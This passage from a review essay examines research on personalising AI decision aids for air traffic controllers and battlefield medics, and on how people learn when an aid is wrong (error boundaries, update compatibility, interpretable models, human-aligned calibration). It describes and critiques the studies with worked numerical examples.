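Acceptance varied significantly across the experimental conditions in three of the four conflicts, but in pairwise comparisons controllers never accepted personal advice significantly more than another kind. The significant differences were between optimized and group advice, with controllers accepting optimized advice more in one Swedish conflict and group advice more in the other. Agreement was higher with personal than with optimized advice in one conflict and lower in another. The evidence that personalization reduces interventions is also mixed. Controllers altered the separation significantly less with personal than with optimized advice in one conflict,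 and significantly more in another.

The personal models may have been poor imitations, since controllers in Italy thought the optimized advice was more like them. If so, the experiment didn't give personalization a fair test, but it also can't show that personalization works. The stronger evidence is still MUFASA, which used real solutions and found a clear effect on acceptance.

The project's design guidelines also claim more than the data support about group preferences. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, write that shaping advice around a group's preferences adds no benefit for acceptance or agreement. But in the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, controllers agreed with group advice significantly more than with optimized advice. Averaging may work well when most controllers solve a conflict in a similar way.

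The MAHALO paper makes a more modest proposal that avoids much of the difficulty: a system could optimize its solutions but let each controller set a few preferences, starting with the separation distance. The controller who likes 7 miles could enter 7, and nobody would have to infer it from six inconsistent examples. People do not always describe their habits correctly, as the Swedish questionnaire showed, but they could correct a setting after seeing the advice it produced.

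Personal models may be more practical for experienced staff. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, cites work suggesting that more experienced controllers stick more closely to one strategy. It also warns against testing such systems on students. In one study, undergraduates with three hours of training differed from professionals, choosing a change of height 72% of the time and a change of heading 9%. Professionals in some studies also prefer changes of height, but MUFASA removed that option from its simulator, so some of the solutions it recorded as a controller's own style may have been second choices.

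### Matching the profession

Carvell and colleagues recently tested two experimental agents against standards that controllers share, using simulator tests from the basic course at NATS, the British air traffic control company. One, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while the other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes for all the aircraft. The agents control the simulated traffic themselves, so the tests measure how well they do this, not how people use AI advice.

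Instructors scored Hawk higher than Falcon on controlling technique because Hawk's solutions looked more like what they teach. Falcon tended to choose highly optimized paths over orderly, repeatable ones. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the same weakness in optimizers generally, whose routes can look erratic to controllers and are hard to put into standard radio instructions.

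Both agents failed on safety in January. After the developers revised Hawk, it passed on controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025. Despite its familiar technique, it still failed on safety, which matters most. Neither agent let aircraft come too close, but the course requires plans that stay safe even if the controller gives no further instruction, the wind changes or a pilot responds late.

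A shared standard is also easier to measure than a personal style. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by the agents. Their scores agreed moderately well and were as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, then asked controllers to watch Hawk and Falcon and comment aloud. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes. This helped the controllers find faults, such as Hawk treating it as a problem that one aircraft was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they considered "basically nothing". They found Falcon's display harder to interpret, though it showed more. They trusted an agent less when they saw it repeatedly control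 traffic in a way they thought unprofessional, even if it was safe. The findings are preliminary and qualitative, but they fit MAHALO's suggestion that a clearer view of a machine can give people reasons to reject it.

### Bad advice in a familiar style

Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO measured whether matching advice to controllers' own solutions makes them miss bad advice. MUFASA's advisories always solved the conflict, and none of MAHALO's seven measures recorded whether a controller caught an error. The experiments can therefore show underreliance, such as rejecting a workable solution, but not overreliance.

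Suppose a controller habitually turns one aircraft right to pass behind the other, and an aid recommends that turn when a third aircraft is in the way. She might accept the advice quickly because it is what she would have done, or she might notice the problem sooner because she knows from experience when that turn goes wrong. To find out which happens, researchers would have to plant unsafe advisories, some in the controller's style and some in a colleague's, and count how many of each she catches. In the online experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people switched to an aid's answer that contradicted their own more often when the aid's errors resembled human ones, which is some reason to worry that controllers would accept unsafe advice in their own style.

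The researchers who developed strategic conformance recognise part of the danger. Westin's thesis warns that matched advice can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs, and Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that it may reproduce human errors. They suggest that a new aid could match its user's solutions at first, then gradually move towards better ones as trust grows. This plan depends on the later solutions being better, because the controller will have learned to trust the aid while its advice mostly matched her own.

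Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from MAHALO that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". But a controller doesn't know in advance whether the system is doing the right thing, and an explanation may reveal that it isn't. Elsewhere in their guidelines, they say that systems should not aim only to mimic people, and should explain their advice when it departs from a controller's preference. That rule would not require an explanation from a system that repeated the controller's mistake.

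Procter and Rouncefield (2025) found in *Trustworthy AI* that British controllers already work safely with imperfect tools. They know when each tool is dependable and have workarounds for when it isn't. Controllers could learn this about an AI aid too, but they would have to see it fail, which the controllers in MUFASA never did.

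## Battlefield triage and AI tuned to the individual medic

The air traffic controllers could disagree about a turn because every option kept the aircraft apart. Medics sorting casualties after an attack disagree about harder choices, even when they are experts whom their colleagues trust. One medic will give her last bag of blood to the soldier closest to death, while another will save it for someone less badly wounded who is more likely to live.

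In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called In the Moment to build AI for decisions such as battlefield triage. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes these as decisions on which trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. Researchers therefore can't use the usual test of comparing the AI's answers with ones that experts have agreed on. The programme instead adapted a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers check whether an algorithm's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines. In the Moment compares the AI's decisions with experts' decisions in the same way, but it also tries to match the AI to one particular person.

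The hope is that medics will trust a machine that shares their priorities. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system. A medic who delegates no longer makes the decision, unlike a controller using a decision aid. Kitware, one of the companies involved, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the programme's second phase began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation.

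### Measuring a medic's priorities

Researchers measure a medic's priorities with short test scenarios called probes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for an attribute called volume of life, the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. Medics who score high tend to treat patients with a good chance of survival, while those who score low go to the most critically hurt.

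Few people lean the same way on every probe, so the team turned each person's answers into a curve that shows how often that person leans each way. The team had also tried using a single number per person, but the match scores then clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions that the team had written to match perfectly.

To compare a medic's curve P with an AI's curve Q, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each curve lies from their average, M = ½(P + Q):

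JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. To simplify, suppose there are only two kinds of answer, and a medic favours saving more people in 80% of probes. The divergence is about 0.07 for an AI that does so in 50% of probes, and about 0.28 for one that does so in 20%.

This score compares overall patterns, not individual decisions. If the medic and the AI each favour the greater number in eight of ten probes, their divergence is zero, even if their two exceptions fall on different probes and they disagree on four of the ten.

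The curves are also based on few answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next.

### Steering a language model

The simplest way to give a language model a medic's priorities is to describe them in its instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well). For each attribute, they wrote one instruction telling the model to weigh it heavily and another telling it to weigh it lightly.

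Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the researchers also combined several answers by voting. To imitate a medic who values fairness, the program collected five answers under the high-fairness instruction and counted each as a vote for the chosen option. It then collected five under the low-fairness instruction and counted each as a vote against the chosen option.

An unsteered model gives the same answer whichever medic it is supposed to imitate, so it averages 50% across high and low targets. With instructions and voting, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. That model is now old. Newer GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on closely followed the priorities researchers set for them in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage. Those priorities concerned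 how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, so the study doesn't show how well the models would imitate a medic's view of fairness.

### One accident, several choices

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of steering. A car has hit a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When steered towards moral desert, the same model chose to treat the bystander first because the bystander had more "moral merit".

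In its later phase, In the Moment used four attributes. These could lead to different decisions if the thief were a soldier in the medic's own unit and the bystander were a stranger, with traffic still speeding past and someone shouting for help farther down the road.

| Attribute | What it measures | What a medic who scores high might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far she ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the bystander first |
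| Affiliation focus | How far she ranks patients by their closeness to her own unit | Treat the thief first |
| Personal safety | How far she puts her own safety first when there is danger | Wait until the traffic stops |
| Search or stay | How far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating those she has found | Go towards the shouting |

A medic who scores low on all four would probably treat the thief first, because he is worse hurt. A medic who favours her own unit would probably do the same. Their choices differ only if the bystander is the one from the unit, so one scenario can't reveal a medic's priorities.

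A system steered to several attributes needs a way to combine them. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tests one method on texts unrelated to triage. A language model scores each option on each attribute, and the program picks the option whose scores are closest to the user's. For example, treating the thief might score 1 for affiliation and 0 for merit, and treating the bystander the reverse. For a medic who scores 0.7 for affiliation and 0.2 for merit, the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 to the first option and 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13 to the second, so the program would choose treating the thief.

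### The test with 64 medics

McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the programme's main test of these four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and give results for 64.

The researchers first measured each participant's attributes, then chose the targets that matched them best and worst from a set of possible targets for the AI. Each participant saw decisions by an AI steered to the best match, an AI steered to the worst match, and an unsteered baseline AI. They rated how much they trusted each AI.

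Participants trusted a decider more when its decisions matched their own priorities, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI was steered on one attribute and 0.23 when it was steered on several. Squaring either figure gives about 0.05, so the match accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. This may overstate the link, because the researchers showed each participant their best and worst matches, and extremes usually produce a stronger correlation than a random selection of deciders would.

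In the other main result, participants who had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible, although this one looks much more impressive. Trust ratings vary partly because some people rate everyone highly, and such differences don't affect the result when each person compares two deciders directly. A forced choice also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so the 85% could include participants who found the aligned AI barely better than the baseline and would rather have delegated to neither.

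The baseline was also a weak comparison, because it had no information about the participant. The result doesn't show whether medics would prefer a matched AI to a skilled colleague, or to an AI with different priorities and a better record.

The participants' attribute scores also predicted how they behaved in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. This is some evidence that the probes measure more than how people answer test questions.

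### Earlier and later trials

In an earlier study in the programme, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics on volume of life and on quality of life, the priority given to patients who will function well afterwards. Match did not significantly predict trust on either.

The team then shortened the scenarios, added estimates of each injury's severity, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. In the next study, the match between participant and AI predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. Match predicted trust for both attributes only after the researchers devised a new scoring method and applied it to the same data. A method chosen after a disappointing result is more likely to produce a finding by chance, so the quality of life result needs to be tested in a new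 experiment.

Summerville, de Visser and colleagues report further evidence from online participants and military triage experts in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). According to Keswani and colleagues' summary of the paper, both groups were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that they perceived as making medical decisions the way they would. This perceived match differs from the match that researchers calculate, and it may partly result from trust, since a medic who likes an AI's decisions for other reasons may conclude that it thinks as she does.

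British researchers repeated the approach in October 2025 in simulated mass-casualty exercises at Colchester and Brize Norton. Langford reports in the *UK Defence Journal* that the AI acted as "lead medic" and that participants learnt only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this kept their opinions of AI out of the ratings, but medics in the field would presumably know they were delegating to an AI. The researchers were still analysing the results when he wrote.

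### The argument for copying the reasoning too

In the Moment matches an AI's choices to a medic's priorities. Keswani and colleagues want cognitive alignment, which would also match the AI's reasoning to the user's. They argue that users need to understand a system's reasons to predict where it will fail. Yet even experts often misread the explanations that current systems give. Psychologists have found that people tend to interpret other minds by comparison with their own, so an AI that reasons in a familiar way should be easier to understand, and people should be more willing to rely on it.

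The claim that familiar reasoning leads to better understanding is the weakest step in the argument. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly. Familiar reasoning could also make a user feel that she understands a system when she has only recognised her own habits in it.

In Keswani and colleagues' survey, about 87% of the 150 respondents could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like AI to two equally accurate alternatives. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, most called accuracy essential. Over a quarter also called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable. Respondents ranked a human-like AI that they could understand and modify above the other versions.

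A medic choosing between real AI systems can't assume they are equally accurate. An AI that reasons as she does may repeat her mistakes, while one that reasons differently may catch them. Keswani and colleagues reply that cognitive alignment need not reduce accuracy, and they cite early work in which it didn't.

The language models in the programme's early work fall short of cognitive alignment. Hu and colleagues' system chooses which patient to treat by a vote among answers, then shows the user a justification picked at random from the winning answers, so the reasons the user reads may not be why that patient was chosen.

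### Learning a person's own rules for kidneys

Keswani and colleagues cite *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, in which Cousins and colleagues try to recover the rules behind a person's choices. Participants saw pairs of patients and chose which should get a kidney. One group of 15 saw each patient's number of dependants, expected years of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. Another group of 40 saw a partly different list.

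The model assumes that people decide in two stages. They first simplify each fact with a rule of their own, for example by noting only whether a patient has any dependants. Then they combine the simplified facts. For patients A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here hᵢ is the person's rule for fact i, and the program learns its shape from the choices. The rule for one fact may also depend on another fact.

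Suppose a participant gives one point to any patient with dependants, however many there are. Patient A has three dependants, patient B has one, and they are otherwise alike. The difference in points is zero, so the model predicts an even chance of choosing either patient. If B has no dependants, the difference is one point and the chance of choosing A rises to 73%. A standard weighted sum would add points for each extra dependant, so it would wrongly predict that this participant prefers A in the first case.

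For a real participant, P4, the program found nearly this rule. Going from no dependants to one mattered far more than going from one to two. The years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants, and past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted P4's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for a standard weighted sum and 70% for a decision tree.

Averaged over all participants, the new model has almost no advantage over the weighted sum. Both scored 90% in the group of 15, and in the group of 40 they scored 90% and 89%. The new model is therefore no less accurate, but this doesn't prove that it has found the rules people really use, since a model with different rules predicts their choices almost as well. The best evidence comes from simulated participants, whose rules the researchers had written themselves. For one of them, the program correctly recovered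 a rule that a patient's time on the waiting list counts only after six years.

### Trust without better outcomes

A medic may trust an AI that shares her priorities even if she loses more patients by using it. The trials measured trust and delegation, but not how many casualties would have survived.

DARPA's premise that some decisions have no right answer holds for the choice between saving the most people and treating the worst hurt, so nobody can mark that choice right or wrong. But an AI that mistakes internal bleeding for a bruise gives bad advice whichever option the medic prefers. Researchers could count such errors, or the expected number of survivors, without settling the moral question. They could start with the severity estimates that Cohn and colleagues showed to participants.

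*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* bases the decision to delegate on a system's accuracy and the actions open to it, as well as on shared values. Suppose a medic wants to treat the worse hurt of two casualties first. One AI shares this aim exactly but misjudges who is worse hurt in 20 of 100 pairs. A second misjudges only five pairs, but in another five it puts a comrade first against her wishes. By her own standard, the first AI gets 80 pairs right and the second gets 90, so she should delegate to the second even though its values match hers less closely.

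Supporters of matching can also answer that an AI can't save lives if nobody will use it, as Keswani and colleagues argue. The British researchers hope that medics who delegate could deal with more casualties in the same time. With fifty wounded and two medics, a fast and mediocre decision may well be better than a good one that comes too late. But this is a claim about survival, which a trial could test by comparing how simulated casualties fare with and without the AI. Keswani and colleagues themselves write that cognitive alignment may be necessary for trustworthy AI in such settings but is not enough to justify using it.

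### Advice that confirms a first judgement

If the medic keeps the decision and uses the AI only for advice, a close match creates a different problem, confirmation bias. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients and triage advice from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more readily when it agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that officials who deal directly with the public also trust AI advice more when it agrees with their own judgement.

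Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be sensible, because a psychologist has good reason to be more confident when an AI agrees with her. If each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they make their errors independently, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

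That reason no longer holds if the AI has learnt to imitate her. An AI that perfectly copied her judgement would always agree with her, and she would still be right only 80% of the time. If she treated its agreement as a second opinion, she would be counting her own opinion twice, much as the Patriot crew did with the missing identification signal.

In an experiment reported in *When two wrongs don't make a right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. Their responses suggest that people follow AI advice more when it mirrors their own flawed estimates. Time pressure appeared to weaken the effect, so it might be smaller among medics in a hurry, though one small online experiment is weak evidence for that. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations fitted to the user's own criteria can steer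 people in a similar way.

### Copying a medic's partiality

An AI matched to a medic who favours her own unit will favour it too. In the Moment measures affiliation and merit explicitly, so a system can be designed to copy this partiality. In the accident with the thief, steering made the worse-hurt patient wait, which was a success by the programme's measure. The medic with the strongest bias would also think the AI that shared it matched her best, so her trust can't alert anyone to the problem. The wounded stranger, who has the most to lose, has no say in which medic the AI imitates.

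One reply is that a system always has some priorities, even if nobody chooses them. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* used 1,248 variants of its cases to examine models that had received no instructions about priorities. All the models gave extra weight to avoiding missed emergencies, but the amount ranged from moderate to strong across models and settings, and clinicians could not easily have guessed it. People can at least inspect a stated priority. This is a good argument for setting priorities openly, but it doesn't show that each medic should get her own, because an army could openly set one policy for all its medics.

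Another reply is to personalise only some attributes. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they would, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured in-group patients. An AI could therefore adapt to a medic's attitude to danger while treating all units alike. Someone other than the user has to set that limit, because the medics who objected to favouritism were the impartial ones, and a medic who favours her own unit may see nothing wrong with an AI that does the same.

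Keswani and colleagues also propose matching the AI to the reasoning a person endorses when calm and rested, and letting her correct habits she dislikes. This could help a medic who is ashamed to find that she treats her friends first, but it would do nothing about a medic who believes, on reflection, that people who cause accidents should wait.

The kidney models show the value and limits of making such rules visible. Alcohol was one of the two facts that mattered most to P4. A reviewer can see this in the learned rule and object to it, which would be much harder with an opaque model that made the same choices. But the rule doesn't show whether P4 thought that drinkers would do worse after a transplant or that they deserved a kidney less, so the reviewer would have to ask P4.

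## Laboratory tests of knowing when the machine is wrong

A reviewer can spend an afternoon questioning P4's rule about alcohol, but a dispatcher has a minute to judge whether the aid is likely to be wrong about a particular caller. In a laboratory game, researchers can control how often and in what pattern an aid fails, and see whether people notice.

### Errors that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong the error boundary. To test how well people learn such boundaries, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned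 the worker nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting made money on average only for kinds of object that Marvin got right more than 80% of the time.

The game randomly selected which kinds of object were defective, so workers could not use their own knowledge. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

One worker was slow to learn when to override Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After a costly mistake, she began to override it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learnt to override those too, and later slipped up on another small red one. She took about 45 rounds to start acting as though Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour.

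The researchers varied the boundary, with 25 workers in each condition. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors fitted one description, such as red squares, than when they fitted either of two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when each object had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider. For a given number of features, workers did better when the description named more of them, even though this made it longer. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors being more specific.

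Workers' learning also depended on how consistent Marvin's errors were. In some conditions Marvin was always right outside the problem group but wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it, and the share of workers who learnt to make the better choice still grew. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the problem group and 15% of the rest, the share stayed near half.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Outside the problem group, accepting Marvin's advice was now worth an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right there, so workers who overrode it everywhere gave up very little. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn.

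Real AI aids can seem inconsistent because the user and the system have different information. Two patients who look alike to a doctor may differ in the software's data, so she can't tell why it fails on one and not the other. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for users to learn. This advice rests on few studies, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing patterns of AI error as scarce.

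### More accurate, but worse for the team

Suppose that in 100 calls, the dispatcher's aid gets the 15 made through an interpreter wrong and the other 85 right. The dispatcher has learnt this pattern, so she decides the 15 herself, gets 12 right, and follows the aid on the rest. Together they get 97 of the 100 right.

An update then raises the aid's own score to 90. The aid now handles every interpreted call correctly but misjudges 10 of the others. Until the dispatcher notices, she keeps judging the interpreted calls herself and following the aid on the other 85. She still gets 12 of the interpreted calls right, but now only 75 of the others. The update has therefore lowered the pair's total by ten, to 87, which is less than the aid would score alone.

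Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose measuring how far an update preserves what users have learnt:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The dispatcher's update has a compatibility of 75/85, or 88%. An update that corrected five interpreted calls and introduced no new errors would also bring the aid to 90, but its compatibility would be 100% and the pair would still score 97 on the first day. Bansal and colleagues confirmed in experiments with the assembly-line game that a more accurate but incompatible update can make a team perform worse.

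On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. They suggest penalizing each mistake during retraining on a case that the old version got right. Developers can raise the penalty to protect users' habits or lower it to gain accuracy.

Compatibility does not depend on whom the errors harm. In the example, the compatible update leaves ten mistakes, all about people who speak through an interpreter, and only the dispatcher can catch them. The incompatible update removes all ten mistakes.

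### Models simple enough to read

A user might read how an aid works instead of waiting for it to fail. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, argues in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can read and stop explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model is in effect a second, simpler model, and if the two always matched, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

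Rudin argues that opaque models often have a negligible advantage in accuracy, their usual defence, when the data are well prepared and made up of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. A reader can also check such a list for a mistyped number, or see that it ignores a fact the reader knows to be important. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more work to build, and that companies may prefer to sell a secret formula.

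Her case against unfaithful explanations is strong, but it doesn't settle whether people use a readable model to catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how much weight the model gave each fact, while others used the same model without seeing the weights.

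Participants who saw the clear model with two facts were better at predicting its prices, so they had a better mental model of it. But they didn't follow its advice any more closely when that would have helped. The model priced some unusual apartments far too high, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights were no better at correcting these mistakes, and in some comparisons they were worse. The researchers suspect the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

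Rudin could fairly reply that the participants were members of the public looking briefly at a price formula, whereas she has in mind professionals and auditors who can study a model at length. The experiment didn't test that use, but it does count against the hope that hurried users will spot a mistake because they can see the formula. The weights showed how three bathrooms affected the model's price, but people still had to notice that three bathrooms made no sense in an apartment that size.

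### How an honest score can mislead

A hurried user can also go by the aid's confidence score. A score is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the calls scored at 40% turn out to be heart attacks. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated score can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions.

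In their paper, confidence means how likely the person or the AI considers a particular outcome, here a heart attack. They call a user rational if higher confidence never makes her less willing to act. A rational user who would send a crew when she and the AI both put the chance at 70% would also send one when both put it at 80%.

Suppose the dispatcher takes 400 calls. On each call, she first either doubts or suspects a heart attack, and the aid then shows a score of 25% or 40%. The table gives the number of real heart attacks in each group.

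| | Aid shows 25% | Aid shows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts it | 10 of 150 (7%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| She suspects it | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The aid is perfectly calibrated, since 50 of the 200 calls marked 25% are heart attacks, as are 80 of the 200 marked 40%. Her own judgement is useful too. Of the calls she suspects, 53% are heart attacks, compared with 20% of those she doubts.

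If sending the advanced crew is correct only when the caller is having a heart attack, the best policy is to send it only to the group with an 80% chance, which gives 300 correct decisions. Under this policy, she would send the crew when she suspects a heart attack and the aid shows 25%, but not when she suspects one and the aid shows 40%. A rational user in the paper's sense would never do that. Her best option is to send the crew whenever she suspects a heart attack, which gives 280 correct decisions.

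This could happen if she and the aid both react to a frightened voice, which is common in panic attacks. When both rate the risk as high, the frightened voice may be the only reason. When she is worried but the aid rates the risk as low, she may have heard something it didn't pick up, such as a mention of an earlier heart attack. The aid's 25% is correct on average over all her calls but badly wrong for those she suspects.

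To rule this out, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez require that the chance of the outcome never fall when the person's confidence and the AI's both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. If *h* is the person's confidence, *b* the AI's, and *Y* = 1 means that the outcome happens, then

P(*Y* = 1 | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

They call this condition human-alignment. The bottom row of the table violates it, because the chance falls from 80% to 40% as the aid's score rises. When the condition holds, a rational user can do as well as anyone could with those two pieces of information. When it holds only approximately, with violations of size α, some rational policy comes within 2.5α of the best, counting a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

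A dispatcher who had seen the table could break the pattern on purpose. But users don't normally have such a table, and it would take a lot of feedback to convince someone that a lower score calls for more action.

### Repairing the score

The fix is multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness. It requires a score to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the person's confidence levels as the groups and prove that this satisfies their condition.

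For the dispatcher, the aid must first know whether she doubts or suspects a heart attack. On calls she doubts, it replaces the old 25% with 7%. On calls she suspects, it replaces the old 25% with 80%. The old 40% was right in both groups, so it stays. The same 400 calls now look like this:

| | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts it | 10 of 150 (aid shows 7%) | 40 of 100 (aid shows 40%) |
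| She suspects it | 40 of 100 (aid shows 40%) | 40 of 50 (aid shows 80%) |

The chance of a heart attack no longer falls at any point as her confidence or the aid's score rises. She can send the crew when the aid shows 80%, and she gets 300 decisions right.

This requires the dispatcher to enter her own judgement before she sees the score, which takes up part of her minute, and the developers need the outcomes of enough calls at each level of her confidence. A score that is accurate within each of her confidence levels already takes her judgement into account, so she should follow it, and her contribution now comes before the advice appears. An aid can meet the condition without going this far, in which case she still has to weigh the score against her own judgement.

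### Four tasks and a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first checked their theory against existing data on 471 Americans who had judged the period of paintings, whether comments were sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether people earned over $50,000 a year. AI advice improved performance on all four tasks, but participants outperformed the AI working alone only at identifying cities, the task that came closest to meeting the condition. That fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers warn that the data can't show what better alignment would do within any one task.

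Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) designed a card game to vary alignment directly, which they describe in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people, of whom 302 only supplied data for the repair and 401 played in one of four groups. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and stated how confident they were that it would be red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. Each point was worth 12 pence.

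The AI was calibrated by design. The game paired each score with two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer. A score of 60% might go with one pile that was 70% red and another that was 50% red.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. The first group saw samples that shifted each pile's apparent share of red cards toward the AI's score, and often past it. When two piles had the same AI score, these players tended to see too few reds from the redder pile and too many from the other, so the redder pile could look less red. The second group saw samples that exaggerated each pile's difference from the AI's score, and the third saw fair samples. The fourth group saw the same kind of misleading samples as the first, but with an AI score corrected by multicalibration.

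| Samples | Largest violation of the condition |
|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.20 |
| Misleading, with repaired score | 0.12 |
| Exaggerated | 0.10 |
| Fair | 0.06 |

When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the groups with exaggerated or fair samples were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than those in the group with misleading samples. Those groups had also seen different cards, so this is weaker support for alignment than it may appear. The analysis accounts for whether a player's first guess was good, but this may not remove every effect of having seen better evidence.

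The repaired score allows a cleaner comparison, because players saw the same kind of samples with and without it. It raised the rate of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, both for players who had started with the best guess (very strong evidence) and for those who hadn't (weak evidence). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer repair with more data to help more, but they have not yet shown this.

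In their appendix, they calculated the best accuracy that a rational player could reach in each group. It barely differed between groups, while players' actual accuracy differed more. The theoretical limit for rational users therefore can't explain most of the differences in players' accuracy. Alignment, or something that went with it in this game, must have helped players get closer to the limit.

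### Fewer things to learn

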